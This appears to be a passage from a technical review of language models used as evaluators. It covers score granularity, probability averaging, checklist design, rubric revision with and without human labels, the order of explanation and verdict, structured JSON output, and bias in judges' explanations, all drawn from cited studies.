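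A finer scale did not help on its own. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the coarser scale, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. GPT-4o strongly favoured round numbers. On MT-Bench, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each. When Wang, Zhang and Choi instead took the average score on the 1 to 99 scale and rounded it to a whole number, ties fell to 3% and accuracy rose to 86.5%.

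The judge's score distribution narrowed when it was asked to write a short explanation first. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The researchers attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty from the final probabilities. Leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used average scores. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

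The small judges did need the explanation when they stated a preference directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt for each way of asking, and none of their judges was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their result is a reason to test whether explanations harm a current judge.

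### Scores that conflict with the judge's own preferences

Coarse scores can also contradict the same judge's side-by-side comparisons of two responses. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) counted a conflict when one response scored higher but the judge did not prefer it, or when the scores were equal but the judge preferred one. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%.

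One of their examples shows how this can happen. Asked to score a travel blog post, a judge put 62% of its probability on a 3 and 38% on a 4. The printed score is 3, the same as for a post on which the judge is certain of a 3, but the average is 3.38. TrustJudge, their proposed method, asks for scores on a 100-point scale, averages them by probability and converts the result back to the original range. This reduced conflicts to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. G-Eval's older averaging method reduced them to 15.8% and 23.2%, so averaging accounts for most of the improvement.

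Fewer conflicts between scores and preferences don't necessarily mean better scores, because the preference may be the mistaken judgment. Part of the reduction also follows from how conflicts are defined. Equal scores count as a conflict when the judge prefers one response, and averaged scores are rarely equal. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's scores were closer than ordinary ones to the human-checked reference on 45% to 57% of items, depending on the judge, which is little better than chance.

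The same experiments included one reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. TrustJudge's averaging reduced the share of pairs on which it had conflicts from 58.8% with ordinary scores to 49.3%. For a standard Llama model of the same size, the share fell from 29.7% to 23.8%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge. A model this small is a poor guide to the reasoning models that evaluators now use.

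### Keeping more of the information

These losses come from recording only the winning category, and an evaluator can avoid much of the loss while still using categories. The simplest way is to store the probability of each verdict, which distinguishes a pass at 55% from a pass at 98%. Wang, Zhang and Choi offered judges two, three or five options for stating a preference and kept the probabilities. With the probabilities kept, adding options did not improve accuracy. Without explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 90.5% with two options, 90.4% with three and 89.5% with five. Llama-3.1-8B, with explanations, scored 74.2%, 73.2% and 70.0%.

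Probabilities also help when a judge's preference reverses after the responses are swapped. Yan advises counting such a pair as a tie, but the judge may have been nearly certain in one order and almost undecided in the other. With three options and explanations, combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o, which was more consistent, gained only 0.3 points.

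Storing probabilities requires no extra calls to the judge, but the evaluator needs access to them. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can read them directly, while a team that uses a hosted model depends on the provider. They were not available for GPT-4 when Liu and colleagues needed them in 2023. Software may also return only the likeliest tokens. The TrustJudge experiments collected the top 20 at each position, which is enough for pass or fail but cannot cover every score on a 100-point scale. If the record puts an explanation before the verdict, nearly all the probability may already be on one verdict by the time the model gives it. Putting the explanation afterwards avoids this, but the model then justifies a verdict it has already given. The probabilities also don't reliably identify borderline cases. On MT-Bench, the spread of GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only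 0.21 to 0.24 with the disagreement among people.

If probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can ask for the same verdict several times and record how often the judge passes the answer. Twenty repeats cost twenty times as much, and the measured pass rate still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Repeating may suit a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning, though Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this. Repeating cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

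Ordered categories recover much of the information that a single verdict loses. When the efficiency formula is extended to them, each category contributes the squared difference in curve height between its two boundaries, divided by its share of the scores, and the efficiency is the sum of these contributions. With three equally common levels, the efficiency is 0.79, so 126 judgments match 100 scores. With five, it is 0.90, so 111 judgments are enough. Harrell (2018) shows that a medical trial can detect smaller effects with ordered outcome categories than with two categories, for the same number of patients. These gains require an analysis that uses the order, and they shrink if nearly every answer falls in one level. The evaluator also has to define each additional boundary clearly, which was the difficulty with "partially satisfied" in *ResearchRubrics*.

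Adding up several pass-or-fail verdicts also produces a graded total. Four criteria give five possible totals but require four judgments, and the benefit depends on how often the criteria fail together. Four independent verdicts reduce random variation as much as four separate measurements would, but if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the four reduce it only as much as 1.6 independent verdicts would.

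## One verdict for each criterion

A total of several verdicts is only as informative as the criteria behind them. An evaluator who splits an overall judgment into yes-or-no criteria, often called checks, has to decide what each one tests and whether a single "no" should fail the whole output.

### From an instruction to a list of requirements

Instructions are the easiest material to split into criteria because they already contain the requirements for the output. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) pairs 500 instructions with 2,250 yes-or-no questions written by experts. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, including whether every review is a single sentence.

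A system's score is the share of requirements it meets across the benchmark:

share of requirements met = Σ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σ *m*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets requirement *j* of instruction *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *m*ᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction *i*. A system that meets all three requirements of one instruction and four of the eight in another scores 7/11, or 64%. Instructions with more requirements count for more, and overlapping questions can penalise one fault several times. A response that omits the hotel summary fails three of the eight questions, because two others ask about the summary's length and content.

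Three experts graded responses from five models to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of grades into comparisons between pairs of models. Agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the questions. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the experts had already rated every response before answering the questions. The questions also covered the requirements of each instruction, while the rating scale described quality in general terms, so the criteria changed along with the format.

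Later methods differ in what they split into separate criteria and who writes those criteria. CheckEval (2024) breaks general qualities such as fluency into yes-or-no questions, TICK (2024) has a language model write a checklist for each instruction, and HealthBench (2025) grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, provides evidence that judges agree more when they give a separate verdict for each criterion. Three judges from different model families graded 16 models. When each judge gave one score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 models. With a yes or no for each criterion, they gave the same rank to 14. The judges also had a checklist as guidance when they gave a single score, so access to criteria doesn't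 explain the difference. The researchers then removed about 35% of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed, and the judges agreed on all 16 ranks. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose which criteria to remove using results from the same models and judges. Agreement also doesn't show that the ranking is right. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria and was one of the 16 models, so the judges may have agreed on a standard that favoured it.

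Checklists do not reliably make judges agree more with people. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges with several kinds of checklist written by GPT-4o. When the judges chose the better of two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. When they scored responses from 1 to 5, half did worst with one of the checklist types. The human scores in the second test were inconsistent, and the judges are now old.

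### The same reports under different criteria

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the criteria and the format separately. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one system, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and no log records who does. Three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, graded reports of the kind an AI security agent would write about these systems. Each system had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated consequence. This made 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones.

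When the only question in the prompt was whether a report was correct, all three judges passed every correct report. They also passed most of the reports that missed a problem (75% for Opus, 83% for Haiku and 100% for Sonnet). The prompt included no instruction to check for completeness.

The researchers then gave the judges two sets of criteria. One had six checks per system, written by hand, and the other had 12, which Opus wrote from the inventory. They presented each set as a list of yes-or-no questions, as a paragraph with one overall verdict, and as a list of points to score from 1 to 5. A report passed the yes-or-no version only if every answer was yes, and the scored version only if every score was at least 4. The table shows the share of correct reports that Sonnet passed.

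| Criteria | Yes-or-no list | One paragraph | Each scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The judges caught every flawed report with both sets of criteria and in all three formats, so specificity was always 100%. Sensitivity fell by about 90 points when model-written criteria replaced the hand-written ones, but changing the format moved it by about four points at most. Switching judges also made little difference. With the yes-or-no lists, the three models passed 96% to 100% of correct reports under the hand-written checks and 0% to 4% under the model-written ones.

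The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required content that the task did not. In the payroll system, one check required the report to recommend closing public access, and another required it to mention minor gaps such as missing resource locks. A report that accurately described the two planted problems and nothing else therefore failed.

The experiment doesn't fairly compare people and models as writers of criteria, because the person who wrote the checks by hand knew which problems the researchers had planted and Opus did not. Opus was also told to write exactly 12 checks, and wasn't told that advice was optional. The fixed number wasn't the main reason its checks failed correct reports, since a version with 4 to 10 checks per system passed only 5.6% of them. The hand-written checks caught none of the 12 reports that omitted a problem their writer had not anticipated.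 All the judges came from one model family. Even so, the experiment shows that the content of the criteria can matter far more than the output format.

Studies cited in Chen and colleagues' survey also show how much the criteria matter. In one study of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another, rubrics generated without quality control lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

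The choice of judge mattered much more when the criteria were vague. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges score each report from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability, without defining scores 2 to 4. When a pass required top scores, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The pass rate measured how readily each model gave a 5. The specific hand-written checks did not have this problem.

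A rubric that rejects nearly everything can still have high overall accuracy, because test sets made by planting errors often contain few good outputs. The model-written version with 4 to 10 checks would be 89% accurate on a set where 90% of reports are flawed, but 52% accurate on a balanced set.

### Why strict checklists reject good answers

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two datasets with human labels. They used 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits and 160 model-written answers and news summaries from RAGTruth, each based on a supplied source. Half the items from each dataset were good. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance, and Sonnet judged the items using the first three, the first six or all ten.

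| Criteria | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

If the two kinds of error matter equally, the checklists gained almost nothing. The average of the two rates was 84% for the free-form verdict on both datasets. With three checks it was 82% on SummEdits and 85% on RAGTruth, and with ten it was 80% and 68%.

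Much of the loss comes from requiring an answer to pass every check. Suppose ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent. The share of good answers that pass all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, requiring an answer to pass all ten rejects about 40% of good answers. Depending on how the errors overlap, the share of good answers that pass can range from 50%, if no two checks ever fail the same one, to 95%, if all ten fail the same ones. On the security reports, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the observed rate to within 2 points. To pass 95% of good answers, ten independent checks would each have to pass about 99.5% of them. Scoring by the share of requirements met reduces the effect of these errors, since a good answer would still score 95% on average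 with a 5% error rate on each check.

Real judges can make more mistakes than that on a single criterion. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) compared a GPT-5.6 judge with the majority verdict of three annotators on criteria for assistants that serve groups of people. The two agreed on 89% of verdicts. But when the annotators found that a response had used a required fact, the judge disagreed 14.2% of the time, typically because the response had paraphrased the fact. If such mistakes were independent, a response that met three of these criteria would pass all three only 63% of the time.

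On RAGTruth, one check caused much of the error. It did not allow any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it, depending on the run. One question asked why Oracle had two chief executives. The source passages reported that Larry Ellison had stepped down and that two people had taken over the role. An answer that gave this as the reason failed the checklist, although the human annotators had found nothing wrong with it.

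The format mattered on this dataset. Sonnet passed 41% of faithful answers when it gave ten separate verdicts, and 75% when it read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict. A judge that gives a single verdict can weigh a borderline inference against the rest of the answer, but when all ten verdicts must pass, that inference alone is enough to fail the answer.

Relaxing the rule can recover many good answers. In the example with a 5% error rate, allowing one failed check raises the pass rate from 60% to 91%. On the security task, three rounds of rewording had left the share of correct reports passed by the model-written checks at 5.6%. Allowing one failed check raised it to 69.4%.

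But forgiving one failure is risky when each check covers a different serious fault. In the payroll system, the hand-written checks caught five flawed reports, and four of these failed only one check. A judge that allowed one failure would have passed all four, including one that never mentioned the missing log. Unless the evaluator weights the checks or marks some as essential, removing faulty checks is safer than allowing one failure on any check.

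### The credit each check earns

To find the faulty checks, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed answer equally among the checks that failed it. If *k* checks fail an answer, each receives 1/*k* of a point, which counts as credit if the answer is flawed and as blame if it is good. Simply counting how often each check fails an answer would be misleading, because several checks may fail the same flawed answer.

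The rule comes from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. If we add the checks to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when we add the first failing check, and each of the *k* failing checks is equally likely to be first.

Their worked example has four checks and five answers, and it can be adapted to the medication task. The checks are:

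- A: Does the answer give a duration of seven days?
- B: Does it say to take the medicine with food?
- C: Does it avoid adding instructions that the source doesn't give?
- D: Does it use a numbered list?

Nobody asked for a numbered list, so D is a mistake by the rubric's author.

| Answer | Human label | Failed checks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B: ½ credit each |
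| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Good | D | D: 1 blame |
| 5 | Good | None | None |

A earns 1.5 points of credit, B earns 0.83, and C and D earn 0.33 each. The credit adds up to three, the number of flawed answers caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of good answers rejected. Removing D would let answer 4 pass, and every flawed answer would still be caught because B and C also fail answer 3. Removing A would let answer 1 through, since no other check fails it.

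Removing C would change no verdict here, but only because no answer failed solely for an unsupported instruction. A check against a rare error can get few or no points in a small sample and still be necessary. The points also depend on the other checks, so the evaluator has to recalculate them after each removal. Once D is removed, removing both B and C would let answer 3 pass.

The method needs only one human label per answer and the verdicts the judge has already given. It assumes that a check's verdict would stay the same if other checks were removed.

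### Revising criteria with and without human labels

Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities is an easier way to revise a rubric, but it can cause correct work to fail. Asgari and colleagues had Opus revise the hand-written security checks this way for four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus had added its own requirements for a good report, including recommendations for fixing each problem.

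Human labels worked much better. The researchers showed Opus 36 reports, each with a pass-or-fail label, and the judge's verdicts under its earlier checks. After one revision, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to at least 80%, and the checks still caught every flawed report they had caught before. The revised checks treated recommendations as optional and included a new open question about any other real weakness in the inventory. That question caught all 12 omissions that the hand-written checks had missed.

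When Opus then reviewed this improved rubric without labels, it judged the open question vague and deleted it in nearly every system. The share of these omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Across all experiments on the security task, including those with Sonnet and Haiku as reviewers, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only two had ever failed a correct report. Restricting Opus to deleting or merging checks did no harm on this task.

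The same thing happened on RAGTruth. On items that Opus had not seen, labels raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and the judge still caught almost as many unfaithful ones. One round of review without labels lowered the share to 46.4%. Asgari and colleagues recommend protecting any check that came from a person or from human labels, and using credit and blame to decide on other changes.

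In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five judges from three providers to test whether disagreement among judges is a better guide to what needs fixing in a rubric than a model's own opinion. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite only those, using the judges' stated reasons but no human labels.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, produced little of this gain. But agreement with the experts, measured by a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and dialogues, agreement among the judges did not rise by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest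 meaningful effect.

Five judges can agree on a reading of an unclear clause that isn't the one people have in mind. Asgari and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They had a model write 72 test reports, along with the verdict each should receive. A judge using the model's own checks agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round, but the same checks still failed 94% of the real correct reports. The model had written both the reports and the checks to the same mistaken standard.

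*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric raised judges' agreement with human scores, though the effect depended on the subject and the judge. Judges also tended to agree more with people where the human annotators agreed with one another, which limits how much rewording the rubric can help.

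### Choosing what to split and what to ask

When a judge checks an answer against a source, it can split either text into parts. Many fact-checking methods split the answer into claims and verify each one. This catches false claims but misses omissions. In the medication example, every claim in the answer "Take 5 mg twice daily for seven days" is true, so the answer passes even though it leaves out the instruction about food. The judge can catch this omission by splitting the source into instructions and checking whether the answer includes each one.

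Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared these methods with an overall judgment. With every method, the judge labelled an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. For the overall judgment, the judge received a rubric that listed correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to split the answer. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a dataset of questions whose full answer has several parts. Half of the test answers were copies of the reference, and the rest covered only about half of the required parts.

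| Judge | Answer split into claims | Overall judgment | Reference split into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

When the answer was split into claims, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial. The prompt for this method did not mention completeness, but adding a mention of it made no difference for Opus on a sample of 50 items. Accuracy stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for versions of the overall judgment. On TruthfulQA, however, where the bad answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer was about as accurate as the overall judgment, or slightly better.

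The advantage of splitting the reference is partly built into the test, since Zhang created the incomplete answers by removing parts of the reference. Zhang also labelled 60 items by hand and accepted some answers that were correct but incomplete. Under those labels the order reversed. Depending on the judge, splitting the answer gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, the overall judgment gave 52 or 53, and splitting the reference gave 50 to 52. These gaps are tiny and the labels come from one person, but they show that the best method depends on whether a "supported" answer must be complete.

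The wording of a single question can matter even more than what the judge splits into separate verdicts. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests had been denied under fixed rules. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had too many assets and already owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar it. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. This was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been turned down again.

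Three judges rated 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. A program that applied the rules determined whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V measured how well each rating separated the useful explanations from the rest, using the probability that a useful one is rated higher than a useless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

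| Judge | "Are the reasons correct?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. The scale, judges and explanations were the same for both, so the improvement came entirely from the question. A low result for correctness does not necessarily mean the judge made a mistake. The housing explanation was correct, but the criterion measured something other than what the applicant needed. Qwen's result shows that a better question helps only if the judge can answer it.

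A vague question about overall quality worked better than a precise question about the wrong criterion. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.89 when asked separately for an overall quality rating, compared with 0.62 for correctness. When it rated quality just after answering whether the advice would work, it scored 0.94 on the same explanations, so the earlier question had influenced the later rating.

Such influence is a reason to judge each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments to limit the influence, known as the halo effect. Separate calls cost more because the judge has to read the same material each time, so Malaquias and colleagues put all the criteria into one call. The influence may also be small when the checks are specific. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, moving a check to a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to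 3.5% of its verdicts, while rerunning the same list changed up to 3.2%.

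## Explanations attached to verdicts

A separate verdict for each criterion shows which requirement an answer failed, and the judge's explanation can show what in the answer is wrong. Evaluators ask for explanations to make the verdict more accurate, to let a person check it, or to collect material for error analysis, in which developers read through failures to decide what to fix. Each use needs separate evidence, because writing an explanation may improve a judge's verdict even if no reader can check the explanation, and a judge can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict.

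### Explanation before or after the verdict

A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. Let *x* be the prompt, *e* the explanation and *v* the verdict. If the explanation comes first, the model draws its verdict from *p*(*v* | *x*, *e*), so a good explanation can improve the verdict and a mistaken one can make it worse. If the verdict comes first, the model draws it from *p*(*v* | *x*), and the explanation that follows cannot change it. The request for an explanation might still affect the verdict, because it is part of *x*.

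In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured the effect of having the judge write an explanation before giving a score. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with detailed criteria written by people. It scored each answer five times, either directly or after writing feedback. The table shows how its average scores correlated with human scores.

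| What the prompt included | Score only | Explanation, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Explanations made almost no difference when the judge had clear criteria. They helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but even then they raised the correlation by only 0.065. Adding criteria to a prompt with a reference answer raised the correlation of direct scores by 0.094, and describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. Explanations sometimes had a larger effect on consistency. On a second benchmark, without a reference answer, Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4o's repeated scores rose from 0.65 with direct scoring to 0.87 when the explanation came first.

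Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the order of verdict and explanation affects a judge's accuracy. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. Compared with putting the explanation first, it raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, so the judges became more lenient. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then base its verdict on it. This is modest evidence for putting the verdict first, because both judges were small and the reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people.

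Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as a reward for training small models. Asking for a verdict and then an explanation gave the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons, ahead of asking for a verdict alone. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have changed it, so any advantage over verdicts alone must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

The order of verdict and justification also mattered little in a fact-checking test. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that putting the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B. LLaDA-8B, which fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, settled on a verdict within the first few passes even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

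The effect of explanations also depends on whether researchers measure consistency or accuracy. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent on many measures when the prompt told them to skip the explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that explanations narrow a judge's score distribution, and they usually got more accurate average scores without them. These findings are compatible because a judge can give consistent scores that are inaccurate.

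### Judges that reason before they answer

Many current judges reason at length before they write any part of the record, so the order of the visible fields should matter less.

Smaller judges seem to benefit most from this reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. The larger models had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that also read images, found clear gains for models with 8 billion parameters and limited gains for models with about 30 billion. One of the larger models got better at judging reasoning tasks but slightly worse at judging open-ended ones.

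Whether reasoning is worthwhile also depends on how hard the judgment is. JudgeBench asks judges which of two responses to a hard problem is correct. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 84.0% on it, matching GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But the small model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, about 170 times as long as a judge of the same size that gave its verdict directly. The extra time could be worthwhile for checking a proof, but checking whether an answer gives the same number of days as its source should need much less reasoning.

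### JSON output and reasoning

Software can process a record most easily in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. A developer can request JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues started a long debate about the drawbacks of such formats with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of four names, but could help on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, when it had to answer in JSON.

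In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison had used different prompts. One prompt for the name task told the model to use a tool but didn't describe the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts and, on the name task, added a reasoning field before the answer. Structured output did slightly better on all three, scoring 77% against 73% on the name task. The criticism of the prompt is sound, but Kurt's employer, .txt, develops software for structured generation, and a difference of four points on 150 questions is only six answers.

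Later tests found that structured formats lowered some models' scores. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON and three other formats. The six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did significantly worse than with free text in 72 of 144 comparisons and significantly better in four. Asking for a format lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the format was requested but not enforced.

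The formats in that study already had a reasoning field before the answer, so adding such a field doesn't always prevent the loss. Most structured outputs were shorter than the free ones, and models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format greatly shortened or lengthened their text. In a two-step method, the model first answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two.

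Researchers still disagree about whether asking a model for JSON or enforcing the format is what lowers performance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. Asking three models for JSON had small effects in both directions, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

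Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot reduce expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the required format and the reasoning must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer. Constrained decoding then removes invalid tokens and rescales the probabilities of the others, so that

*p*(correct answer, constrained) = *p*(correct answer) / *Z*

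where *Z* is the product, over each step of the correct answer, of the total probability of the allowed tokens. It cannot exceed 1. Suppose a judge puts 60% on "fail", which is correct, 30% on "pass" and 10% on "partly", which the format does not allow. Blocking "partly" raises the probability of "fail" to 0.6/0.9, or 67%. The proof doesn't rule out the 25-point loss, because a format that governs the whole output can change the reasoning as well.

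*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows how much the design of the format can affect accuracy. On difficult mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% in JSON, although Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. Fan's format required much more than theirs, including the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. In another test, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% with free reasoning and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it then wrote almost no reasoning.

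A verdict is a classification, and for simple classifications, restricting a model to the permitted labels can introduce very few errors. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared free answers with answers restricted in this way, in plain text. For Gemma 4 31B, the restriction turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 0.05% of items in any of five datasets. For Llama 3.2 1B, it did so on 11.6% of items in a dataset of banking queries.

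But some classifications require a lot of reasoning. In Fan's tests on MMLU-Pro, where the model chooses among ten answers to a graduate-level question, JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 19.3, while Haiku and Sonnet gained slightly. The risk therefore depends more on how much the judge must reason before its verdict than on whether the verdict is a category.

A judge can reason in free text first and fill in the record afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do both in one pass. They let the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then enforce the format. If the whole output must be JSON, an open text field before the verdict gives the judge some room to reason. Without a fixed format, software may fail to find the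 verdict in the text, as it did for about a quarter of one judge's replies in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026).

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People often read an explanation as an account of why the judge chose its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether that is right by changing information that should not affect the verdict. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

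The judges first saw the summaries without labels, then with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older type of program. In other versions, the researchers swapped the labels, used a label that looked credible but contained no information, or revealed the correct labels after the judges had decided under swapped ones. They also padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone.

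| Judge | Chose the first summary, no labels | Chose it when labelled as a language model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% |

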